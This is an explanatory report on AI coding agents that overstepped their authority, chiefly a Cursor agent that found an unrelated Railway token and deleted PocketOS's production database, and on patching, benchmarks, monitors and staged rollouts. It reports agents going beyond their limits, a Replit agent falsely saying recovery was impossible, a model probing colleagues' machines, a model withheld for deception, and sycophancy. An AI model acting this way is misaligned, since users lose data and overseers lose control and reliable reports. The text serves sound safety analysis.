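PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its live database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the day after the deletion. He dates it to the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the same date.

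PocketOS was using Cursor, a popular coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6, which was then Anthropic's flagship model. By Crane's account, events went as follows:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login the system needed did not match.
2. Nobody told it to delete anything, but it set out to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
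3. It searched for a credential that would allow this and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
4. It sent Railway one request containing the token, the delete command and the volume's identification number.
5. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The backups he could see disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. Railway had documented this in the sentence "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest other copy that PocketOS could use was three months old.

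Within ten minutes, Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but it was how the system worked. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the same command. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, and the 48-hour recovery period applied only to people who clicked Delete on the website.

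On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database, a problem he expected to take weeks to fix.

The complete outage was probably shorter than the 30 hours given in many reports, including Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored the three-month-old copy, and his customers were working again, but their records still had large gaps.

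On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Sources still disagree about what PocketOS lost. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a summary written by an AI system, lists "significant data loss". Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer had all its data back. His account fits Crane's announcement better, though Railway and PocketOS both have an interest in the outcome.

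The source of the recovered data is less clear. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made PocketOS's backups "look unavailable" on the website, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site for events such as fires. He does not say which Railway used. Either way, the deletion was irreversible for PocketOS, which could not reach any recent copy. Crane had to run his business for three days without knowing that Railway could reverse it.

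### What the agents wrote afterwards

Both stories spread partly because the agents appeared to confess. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing. The agent at PocketOS listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed when it should have checked. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* concluded that the AI knew it was violating its guidelines and went ahead anyway.

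These statements are poor evidence of why the agents acted as they did. A model asked to explain a disaster generates text that fits the conversation so far, which by then includes a record of the commands and an angry question. It would produce an apology whether or not anything resembling panic or guessing had preceded the deletion. Replit's agent also wrongly claimed that recovery was impossible, which was easy to check, so there is little reason to trust its claims about things nobody can check. To learn why an agent deleted a volume, an investigator would need the log of what the agent had read and written beforehand, and would ideally run the same situation many times with small changes.

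The PocketOS statement is still useful for the rule it quotes, which Crane confirms is consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own. The rule forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. The quoted sentence covers only version control, where programmers already have the best chance of recovering their work, and does not mention storage at a hosting company. Crane nonetheless presents it as a general ban on destructive operations.

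### What caused the deletions and the damage

Both deletions went beyond what the user's instructions allowed, so the model's choice was one cause. Crane stresses that he was paying for the best model available and had given it explicit safety rules, so nobody could tell him to buy a better one. This is a fair answer to the vendors, but one case is not enough to estimate how often that model would do the same thing.

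The second cause was how much the credential allowed. Replit's agent had access to the live database from the start, while the agent at PocketOS had to find a token. Crane writes that every Railway token gave complete power over a customer's account. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and led PocketOS to the broadest.

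Abdelwahab and Crane may be talking partly about different limits. Abdelwahab describes three narrower limits available for tokens, all of which restrict where a token works. Crane also wanted to restrict what a token could do there. PocketOS needed to manage web addresses, presumably for its live system, and a token limited to that system might still have been able to delete the live database. Railway did offer finer permissions, but for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

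The third was the lack of a confirmation step. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to change their minds about a deletion, but its programming interface, which programs use to send requests, carried out the same command immediately. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message. O'Reilly's *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database* objects that programming interfaces exist for automation, and that customers who want a person to approve each step have always had to build that themselves. This is an accurate description of existing practice but a less convincing reason to keep it, since Railway was encouraging its customers to connect agents to its service.

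The location of the backups largely determined how much damage each deletion did. The agent's command could not reach Replit's database history, so Lemkin could still use it. PocketOS's ordinary backups were in the volume that the agent deleted.

Keeping a copy elsewhere also protects against accidents that don't involve agents. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets, and the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). In a later note on the same page, its publisher adds that Google Cloud blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026, taking Railway offline. A customer whose only copies were with Railway would have had to wait for both companies to resolve the problem.

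### Systemic failure or ordinary carelessness

Crane argues that a systemic failure harmed PocketOS, because companies connect agents to live systems faster than they build safeguards. In his post, he asks for confirmations, narrower tokens, backups stored elsewhere and published commitments on recovery times. He also wants the companies to stop relying on written instructions to the model as their only protection. He blames Railway more than Cursor, because Railway's design exposed every customer with live data on the service.

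Other engineers saw an ordinary lapse in access control. Security Boulevard's *Nobody Asked AI to Delete Anything* (2026) argues that a token limited to managing web addresses would have made the incident impossible. Voice of the DBA's *Limit the Blast Radius* (2026), a database specialist's blog post, criticizes both PocketOS and Railway and notes that people have made the same mistake without any AI. Replying to critics, Crane accepted that PocketOS had been wrong to keep a key to the live system on its computer, but he compared himself to a driver who pays for airbags and discovers after a crash that the car has none.

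The access control argument is right that if the only token within reach could not delete storage, the model's bad choice would have produced an error message. But this is a weaker answer to Crane than it first appears, because he is asking for narrower tokens, among other things. The two sides mostly disagree about who was responsible for providing and choosing them. Security Boulevard also concedes that access is almost never limited precisely in practice, because broad access is quicker to set up and its risk stays hidden until something goes wrong. It is hard to call a precaution ordinary when almost nobody takes it, and its absence across an industry is roughly what Crane means by "systemic".

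Agents also make forgotten tokens more dangerous. A token left in an unrelated file used to be a risk mainly if a thief got into the computer, but an agent can read through the same files in seconds while trying to finish its task. According to O'Reilly's article, giving an agent a limited token is not a complete solution if it can find a stronger one nearby, as had recently happened to one of the writer's clients. The article recommends a sandbox, a restricted space where the agent can see only some of the files, but notes that this makes the agent less useful. It adds that a person making the same series of mistakes would have needed much longer and might have noticed partway through.

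### What Railway's patch changed

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Because Railway runs the service, customers did not have to install anything. The change protects them from mistakes by scripts and employees as well as by agents.

By August 2026 Railway was also emailing customers a link to cancel a deletion. The 48-hour delay before deletion caused some confusion. In the forum thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user meirelon reported that the delete command did nothing, and had kept repeating it because the volume still appeared in the list. The command had worked, but the 48 hours had not yet passed.

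Railway's initial changes did not narrow the access of tokens customers had already created. Abdelwahab promised only to review how customers choose a token's level of access. The patch did not address the model's choice or Cursor's handling of it. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. At other hosting companies, a mistaken deletion may still be permanent. According to O'Reilly, the largest cloud companies do not keep spare copies to protect customers from their own valid delete commands.

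Makers of other tools have had to fix similar problems. In July 2026, a year after the Replit deletion, Madden wrote in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that coding agents "keep wiping production databases". He was announcing a new version of the software his company, Prisma, makes to connect programs to databases. The new version removes the command that resets a database, but agents working with older versions can still use it.

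PocketOS got its data back because Railway had kept copies. Railway's change to its delete command did not recover any data. Neither the copies nor the patch could make up for the weekend that Crane and his customers spent reconstructing bookings, or for the disruption to people standing at rental counters on Saturday morning. The recovered database would also have stopped at Friday afternoon. Any bookings the rental firms had entered since then were in the three-month-old copy, so somebody had to combine the two.

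## What a patch to an agent can fix

Railway's new delay may keep what happened to PocketOS from happening to another customer. A patch is meant to prevent repeats, and in ordinary code it can do so completely. Suppose the shop's misaddressed emails came from a line of code that looked up customers by surname instead of customer number. A programmer corrects the line and writes a test with two customers called Garcia, which fails on the old code and passes on the new. The program does the same thing whenever it gets the same input, so the test will keep passing until somebody changes the code again. The correction removes this fault, though it may break something else, as Honeywell's did on Multics.

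If the code was fine and the model itself picked the wrong Garcia, the cause is somewhere among the billions of numbers that training adjusted, and nobody can point to the ones responsible. The same request can also produce different results on different runs, so one passed test proves little. The maker needs repeated trials, thousands of them if the mistake is rare.

The maker of an agent has five main ways to correct it. The times below are rough and assume the maker runs the agent on its own servers.

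| Correction | How fast | How far the maker can verify it | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Minutes to hours | Only by repeated trials | Behaviour in unrelated tasks |
| A changed tool or credential | Hours to weeks | Almost fully, by attempting the forbidden action | Tasks that need the lost access |
| An added check | Days to weeks | Fully for a fixed rule, by repeated trials for a classifier | Legitimate work that the check blocks |
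| A retrained model | Weeks or more | Only by repeated trials | Anything the model does |
| A return to the previous model | Hours to a day | Well, from the old model's record in use | Improvements made since then |

### New instructions

Rewriting an agent's instructions takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so makers often try it first, but it is much harder to know whether a new instruction has worked. The AI Village's operators used this kind of fix when they forbade unsolicited email.

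*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, October 2026) tested how ten models decide between acting and asking. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

Some results support using instructions as a fix. When a written rule settled what to do, the three models Pochampally tested on such cases made the right decision 97.3% to 100% of the time, averaged over cases that called for acting and cases that called for asking. Their few errors were unnecessary questions. But Jason Lemkin's code freeze was also a clear rule, and it failed during a long project. IT Brief reports that OpenAI found its long-running model retained instructions less reliably in long runs. A model may therefore follow a rule in a short test but break it several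 hours into a task.

Most requests don't come with a rule that settles every case, so Pochampally wrote pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature. Making the action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Some pairs accidentally differed in other ways too, so the figures are approximate, but irreversibility evidently affected some models much more than others.

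Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten stopped to ask the user less often than they had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell the most, from 47.5% to 4.2%, although its judgments had agreed with the human annotators' more often than any other model's.

The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. For example, the tasks did not show the model a proposed action or mention permission. Even so, a maker who checks a new instruction by asking the model what it would do will probably overestimate how cautious the agent is. Rewording a question without changing its meaning also changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 points, though the largest change for Claude Opus 4.8 was 4.2. An edit meant to stop one mistake could therefore change a good deal of other behaviour.

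### Changed tools and added checks

Changing an agent's tools or credentials is the closest thing to an ordinary patch, because the fix is in ordinary code. After Replit removed its agent's ability to change the live database directly, a tester could attempt a change and see it fail. But that test covers only the direct route, not a stray credential like the one at PocketOS.

A patch can add a check that examines each action the agent proposes before the harness carries it out. A fixed rule, such as "send order details only to the address on the order", is as easy to test as other code. But no fixed rule can settle whether a user's vague request covers a particular action, so Anthropic added an action classifier to its coding agent, Claude Code. The classifier is a separate model that allows or blocks actions the agent proposes.

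In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* disclosed that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tries a force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. The user asked for tidying but did not mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of an earlier action as approval of a similar one.

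Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It doesn't specify the drawbacks, which were presumably more interruptions to work that users had asked for. The diagnosis rests on only about nine actions (17% of 52). The result is still discouraging for anyone who expects to patch agents like ordinary software. Anthropic had real examples of the fault, a plausible explanation and full control of the instructions, which would usually be enough to fix ordinary code.

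Part of the difficulty may be that people disagree about what a request permits. In 12 of Pochampally's scenarios, the proposed action went beyond what the user had asked for, such as moving a meeting when the request was to review a calendar for conflicts. In eight of those, at least two of the three annotators, all computer science students, would still have let the agent act. A maker can't write the correct boundary into a prompt if reasonable users would draw it differently.

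### Going back to the previous model

OpenAI used two of the quicker corrections in April 2025. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on April 28. The restoration took about a day.

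OpenAI later explained that the update had done well in its tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. The rollback worked because the older model flattered people less and already had a record with millions of users.

The rollback also removed whatever the update had improved, and it could not help users who had already acted on bad advice. With a chatbot, the user at least decides whether to act, but a sycophantic agent might carry out the bad idea itself. After a rollback, the older model could also still read any notes the newer one had saved in the agent's memory.

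### Retraining and checking the result

Retraining can fix faults that instructions don't. After failures led OpenAI to pause its long-running model in 2026, the company retrained the model to follow instructions better in long runs. It also added a monitor for whole sessions and let users decide whether to continue a session the monitor had paused.

OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one of them, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared, logged in to other machines belonging to the same employee, and tried unsuccessfully to enter colleagues' machines. This had little effect, but the agent at PocketOS also began by looking for access that its task had not given it.

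Replaying old failures is sensible, but it shows mainly that those failures are now less likely. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that learning from use can work if the developer finds the underlying problem, but he writes that a developer who uses it to "patch the marginal issue over and over" is sitting on a time bomb. The Securities and Exchange Commission made much the same complaint about Knight Capital. OpenAI's response combined a change in training, which targeted a cause, with monitoring, which catches bad actions whatever their cause.

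OpenAI has also tried to predict faults nobody has reported yet. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks* describes a system that simulates real use before a release. OpenAI said its predictions were mostly accurate, and that only one differed from the later real rate by a factor of ten or more. Such predictions are useful, but by that measure one that was off by a factor of nine would still count as a success. A maker that expects one bad action a day and gets nine may not mind if they are typing errors, but it would mind a great deal if they disclosed private data.

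### Would a better model overstep less?

Many users expect the next model to solve the problem. The most direct evidence on this comes from AuthorizationBench, introduced in October in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It measures out-of-authorization actions, which are actions the user's instruction didn't allow, whether or not they do harm.

Zhang and colleagues began with 44 documented cases from forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions would go too far. In one case, the user asks why a program won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there from the user's account. They then expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure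 on the agent.

Every task was run with four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Each model ran at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, which made 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. The agents took an action they weren't authorized to take in 19.2% of runs. Rates for individual configurations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3.

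| Comparison | Share of runs with an out-of-authorization action |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure or prompt injection, in matched tasks | 23.5% or 17.6% |
| Action without or with direct harm, in matched tasks | 20.8% or 17.9% |
| Agent did not or did consult the user before finishing | 21.6% or 14.0% |

Zhang and colleagues built the tasks to put agents under pressure, for instance through a vague instruction, a tempting shortcut or a message from somebody without authority. They also used no access controls, because they wanted to see whether agents would take forbidden actions when nothing stopped them. The 19.2% therefore does not estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to go beyond what the user authorised in one of them, but this holds only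 for tasks like theirs. The figure may be too low in other respects, because the automated judge looked only for actions listed in advance and the runs were too short to show failures that appear after hours of work.

More reasoning made no difference overall. In individual configurations, the rate fell by as much as 5.9 points or rose by as much as 5.6, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Chance alone could move the rate by up to about six points between two runs of 286 tasks. A maker who ran the benchmark once before a patch and once after could easily mistake random variation for a modest improvement.

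The choice of model mattered more, with average overstepping rates from 15.4% to 23.7%. But a model that is better at finishing tasks is not necessarily better at staying within its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of the tasks, yet GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest overstepping rate of any configuration and GLM 5.3 had the highest. The harness could matter too. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's, so a patch to the harness may change how an agent behaves even if the model stays the same.

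A perfect defence against prompt injection would leave much of the overstepping in place, because the agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than when the task contained planted text. Makers who look only for harmful results would also miss the 36.6% of out-of-authorization actions that occurred in tasks where the action did no direct harm.

Agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, which suggests an obvious patch of making agents ask more. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, but it is still a correlation. Agents may ask more readily in tasks where the boundary is easier to see, and would then have overstepped less anyway. In addition, the simulated user always replied and was instructed to refuse every forbidden action, whereas a real person may be away or may approve without reading.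 Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real users before anyone treats asking as the cause of the lower rate.

### Keeping a model back

A company can also withhold a model whose faults it hasn't fixed. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond a request without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its actions.

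The fault may have come with an improvement. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, writes that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Users want an agent to keep trying after its first method fails, but a persistent agent may then try something unauthorised, such as using somebody else's password. Retraining it to give up sooner could make it less useful.

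The poor reporting is at least as worrying for anyone hoping to patch the model later, because users often rely on the agent's account of what it did, which can be wrong, as it was at Replit.

Withholding a model keeps its faults away from customers but makes them wait. In this case the wait was short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month the company said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Strict requirements help only with faults that the tests can detect, and the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users had done well in its tests. A model can also do damage while only its maker is using it, as OpenAI's internal research model did when it spent tokens from a crypto wallet.

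## Releasing agents in stages

A company that has tested a new agent can release it in a staged rollout, giving it to a small share of users first and then to more if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose the shop's email agent comes from a supplier that serves thousands of shops. The supplier gives a new version to 1% of them and leaves the rest on the old one. After three days it compares failed tasks, bounced emails and complaints in the two groups. If the new version has done no worse, the supplier extends it to 10% of shops, then half, then all of them. Otherwise it keeps the new version at 1% or returns those shops to the old one.

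Engineers call the first group the canary and the remaining users the control. Google's *Canarying Releases*, from the same handbook as the error budget, describes a new version that fails 20% of requests. Releasing it to everyone would cause 20% of all requests to fail, but releasing it to a 5% canary reduces that to 1%. Google's engineers need separate figures for each group to see the canary's 20% failure rate, because they could mistake the overall rate of 1% for an ordinary bad day.

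The control group matters because conditions change from day to day. If a supplier switched every shop to the new version on a Monday, it would have to compare a working day with a weekend. It could easily blame the new version for Monday's extra complaints, or miss a real fault among them.

The comparison is useful only if the early users resemble the later ones. Summer Yue in effect ran a staged rollout when she tried OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks before using it on her real one, where it failed. She blamed the failure on compaction, which the small inbox apparently never triggered.

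The faults also have to show up in the measurements. Google recommends watching at most a dozen metrics, starting with clear signs of trouble such as failed requests and slow responses. An agent that emails one customer's order to another causes neither, since the mail system records a successful delivery. In a footnote to its chapter, Google acknowledges that its estimate of the harm from a bad canary leaves out incidents "such as a data leak".

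Finally, a staged release must give people time to react. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one complete piece of work takes, which for some agents is many hours. Losses must also build up slowly enough for a person to step in. Knight Capital's fault began on one of eight servers, which accidentally resembled a small release stage, but the losses mounted too fast for its engineers to contain them.

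### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells a security program, called a sensor, that runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. In 2024 the company released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small data files describing new attack techniques. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these files were meant to help the company respond to new threats quickly, and they did not go through the same stages.

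On 19 July 2024, one of these files required the sensor to read the 21st item in a list. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the sensor supplied only 20 items, so it read past the end of the list in memory, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had existed since February. CrowdStrike's tests missed it because the test files accepted any value in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to read it. Four earlier files had worked on customers' machines for the same reason.

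CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices in that time. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Microsoft published instructions for repairing machines by hand and assigned hundreds of engineers to help. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to come back online.

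If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would probably have known within minutes. It now releases these files in stages, with a waiting period after each one, and lets customers choose when and where they receive them. The drawback is that most customers wait longer for protection against a new attack. In this case a delay would have done little harm, because the file was meant to gather information about possible new techniques.

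This was close to an ideal case for a staged rollout, because computers crashed soon after receiving the file and the crashes were obvious. An agent's mistake may be harder to catch this way, since it may affect only one user in thousands and look like ordinary work.

### What a small stage can show

Suppose an agent handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, and one session in 20,000 ends in an unrecoverable loss, such as a deleted database with no backup. The developer doesn't know this rate and hopes to learn about it from a small release stage.

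| Share of sessions | Sessions a day | Average losses a day | Chance of at least one loss in three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.05 | 14% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 5 | Almost certain |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 50 | Almost certain |

A 1% stage runs 30,000 sessions in three days, so the chance that it contains at least one loss is:

**1 − (1 − 1/20,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 78%**

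That leaves a 22% chance that the developer sees a perfect record and releases an agent that will cause 50 unrecoverable losses a day.

The shortcut for rare faults, which statisticians call the rule of three, also works in reverse. After 30,000 sessions without a loss, the developer can be 95% confident only that the loss rate is below about 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. That would still allow 100 losses a day at full release, twice what this agent actually causes. To be equally confident of no more than one loss a day, the developer would need three million sessions without a loss, which would take 300 days at 1% of traffic.

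These figures hold only if the developer hears about every loss. If only one victim in five reports it, the chance of learning of any loss during the three days falls from 78% to 26%. The early sessions must also be like the later ones. If the fault affects only people with enormous inboxes, and the first 1% of users includes none of them, the developer will not find it at that stage.

The control group helps little with faults this rare. Suppose the old version caused losses half as often, in one session in 40,000. The control group's 2,970,000 sessions would contain about 74 losses, enough for the developer to estimate the old rate quite well. But the old version would also have a 53% chance of causing at least one loss in 30,000 sessions, so a developer who stopped every rollout at the first loss would stop about half of the releases that had made nothing worse.

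Widening the release in several steps catches many of the faults that a single small stage misses. If the fault goes unnoticed at 1%, the next stage, at 10%, will produce about five losses a day, with a 99% chance of at least one on the first day. If the release went straight from 1% to everyone, about 50 people would lose their data on the first day. Google likewise recommends watching for the clearest signs of trouble in a small first stage and using larger stages to build confidence. A fault in one session in a million would probably go unnoticed through three days at 10% as well.

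### Early users and late harm

A staged rollout reduces the number of actions per day in the formula for harm during each stage. Over three days, a release at 1% causes 1.5 losses on average, compared with 150 at full release, and the developer still learns from real requests. Rolling back is also easier when few people rely on the new version.

OpenAI's Operator shows a benefit and a limitation of releasing agents in stages. OpenAI released the agent in January 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. Within weeks, Geoffrey Fowler's unwanted eggs had exposed a fault in how it asked for confirmation. Most of OpenAI's customers did not yet have the agent, so the small first stage limited how many people the fault could affect. But Fowler writes a newspaper column, so OpenAI was almost certain to hear about the purchase, whereas an ordinary subscriber might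 not have reported it.

Releasing an agent in stages reduces the number of losses but doesn't make any of them easier to undo, so it doesn't support the premise that a fix leaves users about as well off as before. It does make compensating users more affordable. At $2,000 each, the hypothetical agent's losses would come to $1,000 a day in the 1% stage and $100,000 a day at full release, so a developer could promise to repay every early user for any loss that money can cover. The developer could also recruit volunteers and tell them the risk, as Linux did with its experimental versions. Neither measure protects the people the agent contacts, such as Rob Pike, who had not volunteered.

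Some harm appears only after a stage ends. CrowdStrike's mismatch went unnoticed for almost five months, while four files deployed successfully. The agent incidents in Manifold's record took a median of 70 days to discover, and few companies will hold a release at 1% for that long while their competitors ship. Developers can at least record what the agent does in each stage, so they can find and warn affected users when a fault appears. They can also keep a small group on the old version after the full release for comparison.

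Attackers may wait until the agent has enough users to be worth attacking. Suppose somebody discovers that text planted on a popular web page can make the new version forward its user's mail. During a 1% stage, only about one in a hundred agents that read the page will be vulnerable, and using the trick will alert the developer, so a patient attacker will wait for the full release. Even a long early stage without attacks can't rule this out, so the developer has to pay people to attack the agent before widening the release, as Anthropic did before making auto mode a default.

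New uses are harder to plan for. A shop that adopts an agent to answer questions about deliveries may connect it to the refund system six months later. The developer's careful rollout covered only the first job. In terms of risk, connecting a tool that moves money is a new release, even though the developer has changed nothing, and the shop would be wise to start with a few refunds.

### Staging by what the agent may do

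A developer can also expand the agent's powers in stages. The supplier's new email agent could work for every shop at first but only write drafts. It could then be allowed to send routine replies, and later to issue refunds.

This largely avoids the problem of small samples. Three days of drafting for all users would produce three million sessions, a hundred times as many as the 1% stage, with no unrecoverable losses from sending. If no draft had the wrong address, the rule of three would put the rate of misaddressed emails below one in a million, or about one a day at full release. A simple program could check all three million drafts by comparing each address with the one on the order. For faults that are harder to recognise, such as a tactless reply to a bereaved customer, the supplier would have to rely on people reading a sample.

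Google describes a similar technique called traffic teeing. The old version answers real requests while the new version receives copies of them, and engineers compare the two sets of responses before discarding the new version's. For an agent, the harness could record each proposed action without carrying it out. This works well for a single email but badly for a task of 200 steps, because each step depends on the result of the one before. If the third action never happens, the agent is soon acting on assumptions that don't match the real state of the system. Copied requests can also have real effects if the two versions share a database or a payment account.

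Drafting can't reveal every fault, so the developer eventually has to let the agent act. The developer can then combine the two methods by giving each new power to a few users first. A supplier might let the agent draft messages for every shop, send them for a tenth of the shops and issue refunds for 20.

Some current products are moving roughly this way. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 describe a computer use beta that is reaching Team and Enterprise organisations gradually and lets Claude operate only the desktop applications each user allows. A personal finance feature, available only to US subscribers, links to customers' bank accounts so they can see their balances and ask questions about their money. A wrong answer could mislead someone badly, but answering questions about an account is a smaller power than making payments from it.

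### How Anthropic released auto mode

Auto mode in Claude Code replaces most approval prompts with the action classifier, so releasing it gave the agent more freedom as well as more users. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan. Users had to turn it on, and Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage.

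Anthropic gave more customers access to auto mode over the next few months. Max subscribers could use it with one model, Opus 4.7, from 16 April, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). Anthropic extended it to the Pro plan in the week of 18 May (*Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). At the start of June, customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud could opt in (Anthropic, 2026), and by 10 July every Claude Code user could use it.

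Until August, users had auto mode only if they or their employer chose it. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) confirmed that day in *PSA*. As a default, it also reaches people who never look at their settings. Anthropic had announced this a week earlier in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and left Enterprise customers on the old default so that their administrators could review the change.

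According to later changelog entries (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic extended the default on 28 September to sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, including Enterprise. Most other Claude apps were due to follow in the last week of October, again beginning with Pro, Max and Team. Anthropic said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. Enterprise programmers therefore had the new default in Claude Code about a month before ordinary subscribers were due to get it in the apps.

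The sequence gave Anthropic almost five months of real use before it changed anyone's default, and administrators could refuse the change. It was weaker as an experiment because it had no control group like Google's. Anthropic chose the early groups by plan, and people within them chose whether to take part. Somebody who switches on a research preview probably watches the agent more closely than somebody who has never opened the settings. If the first users followed the advice about isolated environments, their good results are also weak evidence about an agent running on an ordinary laptop with a forgotten token in one of its files.

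Before changing the default, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in the kind of work they did.

Leaving the large companies until late was prudent, since a bad command could do them more harm. But it also meant that Anthropic learned least from the earlier stages about the customers a mistake would harm most. Anthropic still starts terminal and VS Code sessions in manual mode for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. If a fault appears after the full release, Anthropic can respond quickly by turning auto mode off from its own servers, after which new sessions start in manual mode.

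Anthropic has already reversed one step. On 29 September it made auto mode the default for some unattended runs, in which a script starts the agent and nobody may be watching. The change applied to customers who reached Claude through another company's cloud or had turned off telemetry, the usage reports that software sends back to its maker. On 16 October Anthropic returned these runs to manual mode, which refuses any action that needs approval unless the customer has arranged for approval. The changelog does not include a reason. Without telemetry, though, a developer has little data for comparing one stage with the next and depends on customers to report problems. The reversal changed the default for later runs, but any irreversible actions taken during the previous 17 days remained.

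## Limiting actions that cannot be undone

The harder an action is to undo, the less freedom an agent should have to take it alone. In one day the shop's email agent might look up a thousand orders and send ten emails. Only the emails can't be undone, so it makes sense to let the agent look up orders freely and focus oversight on the emails.

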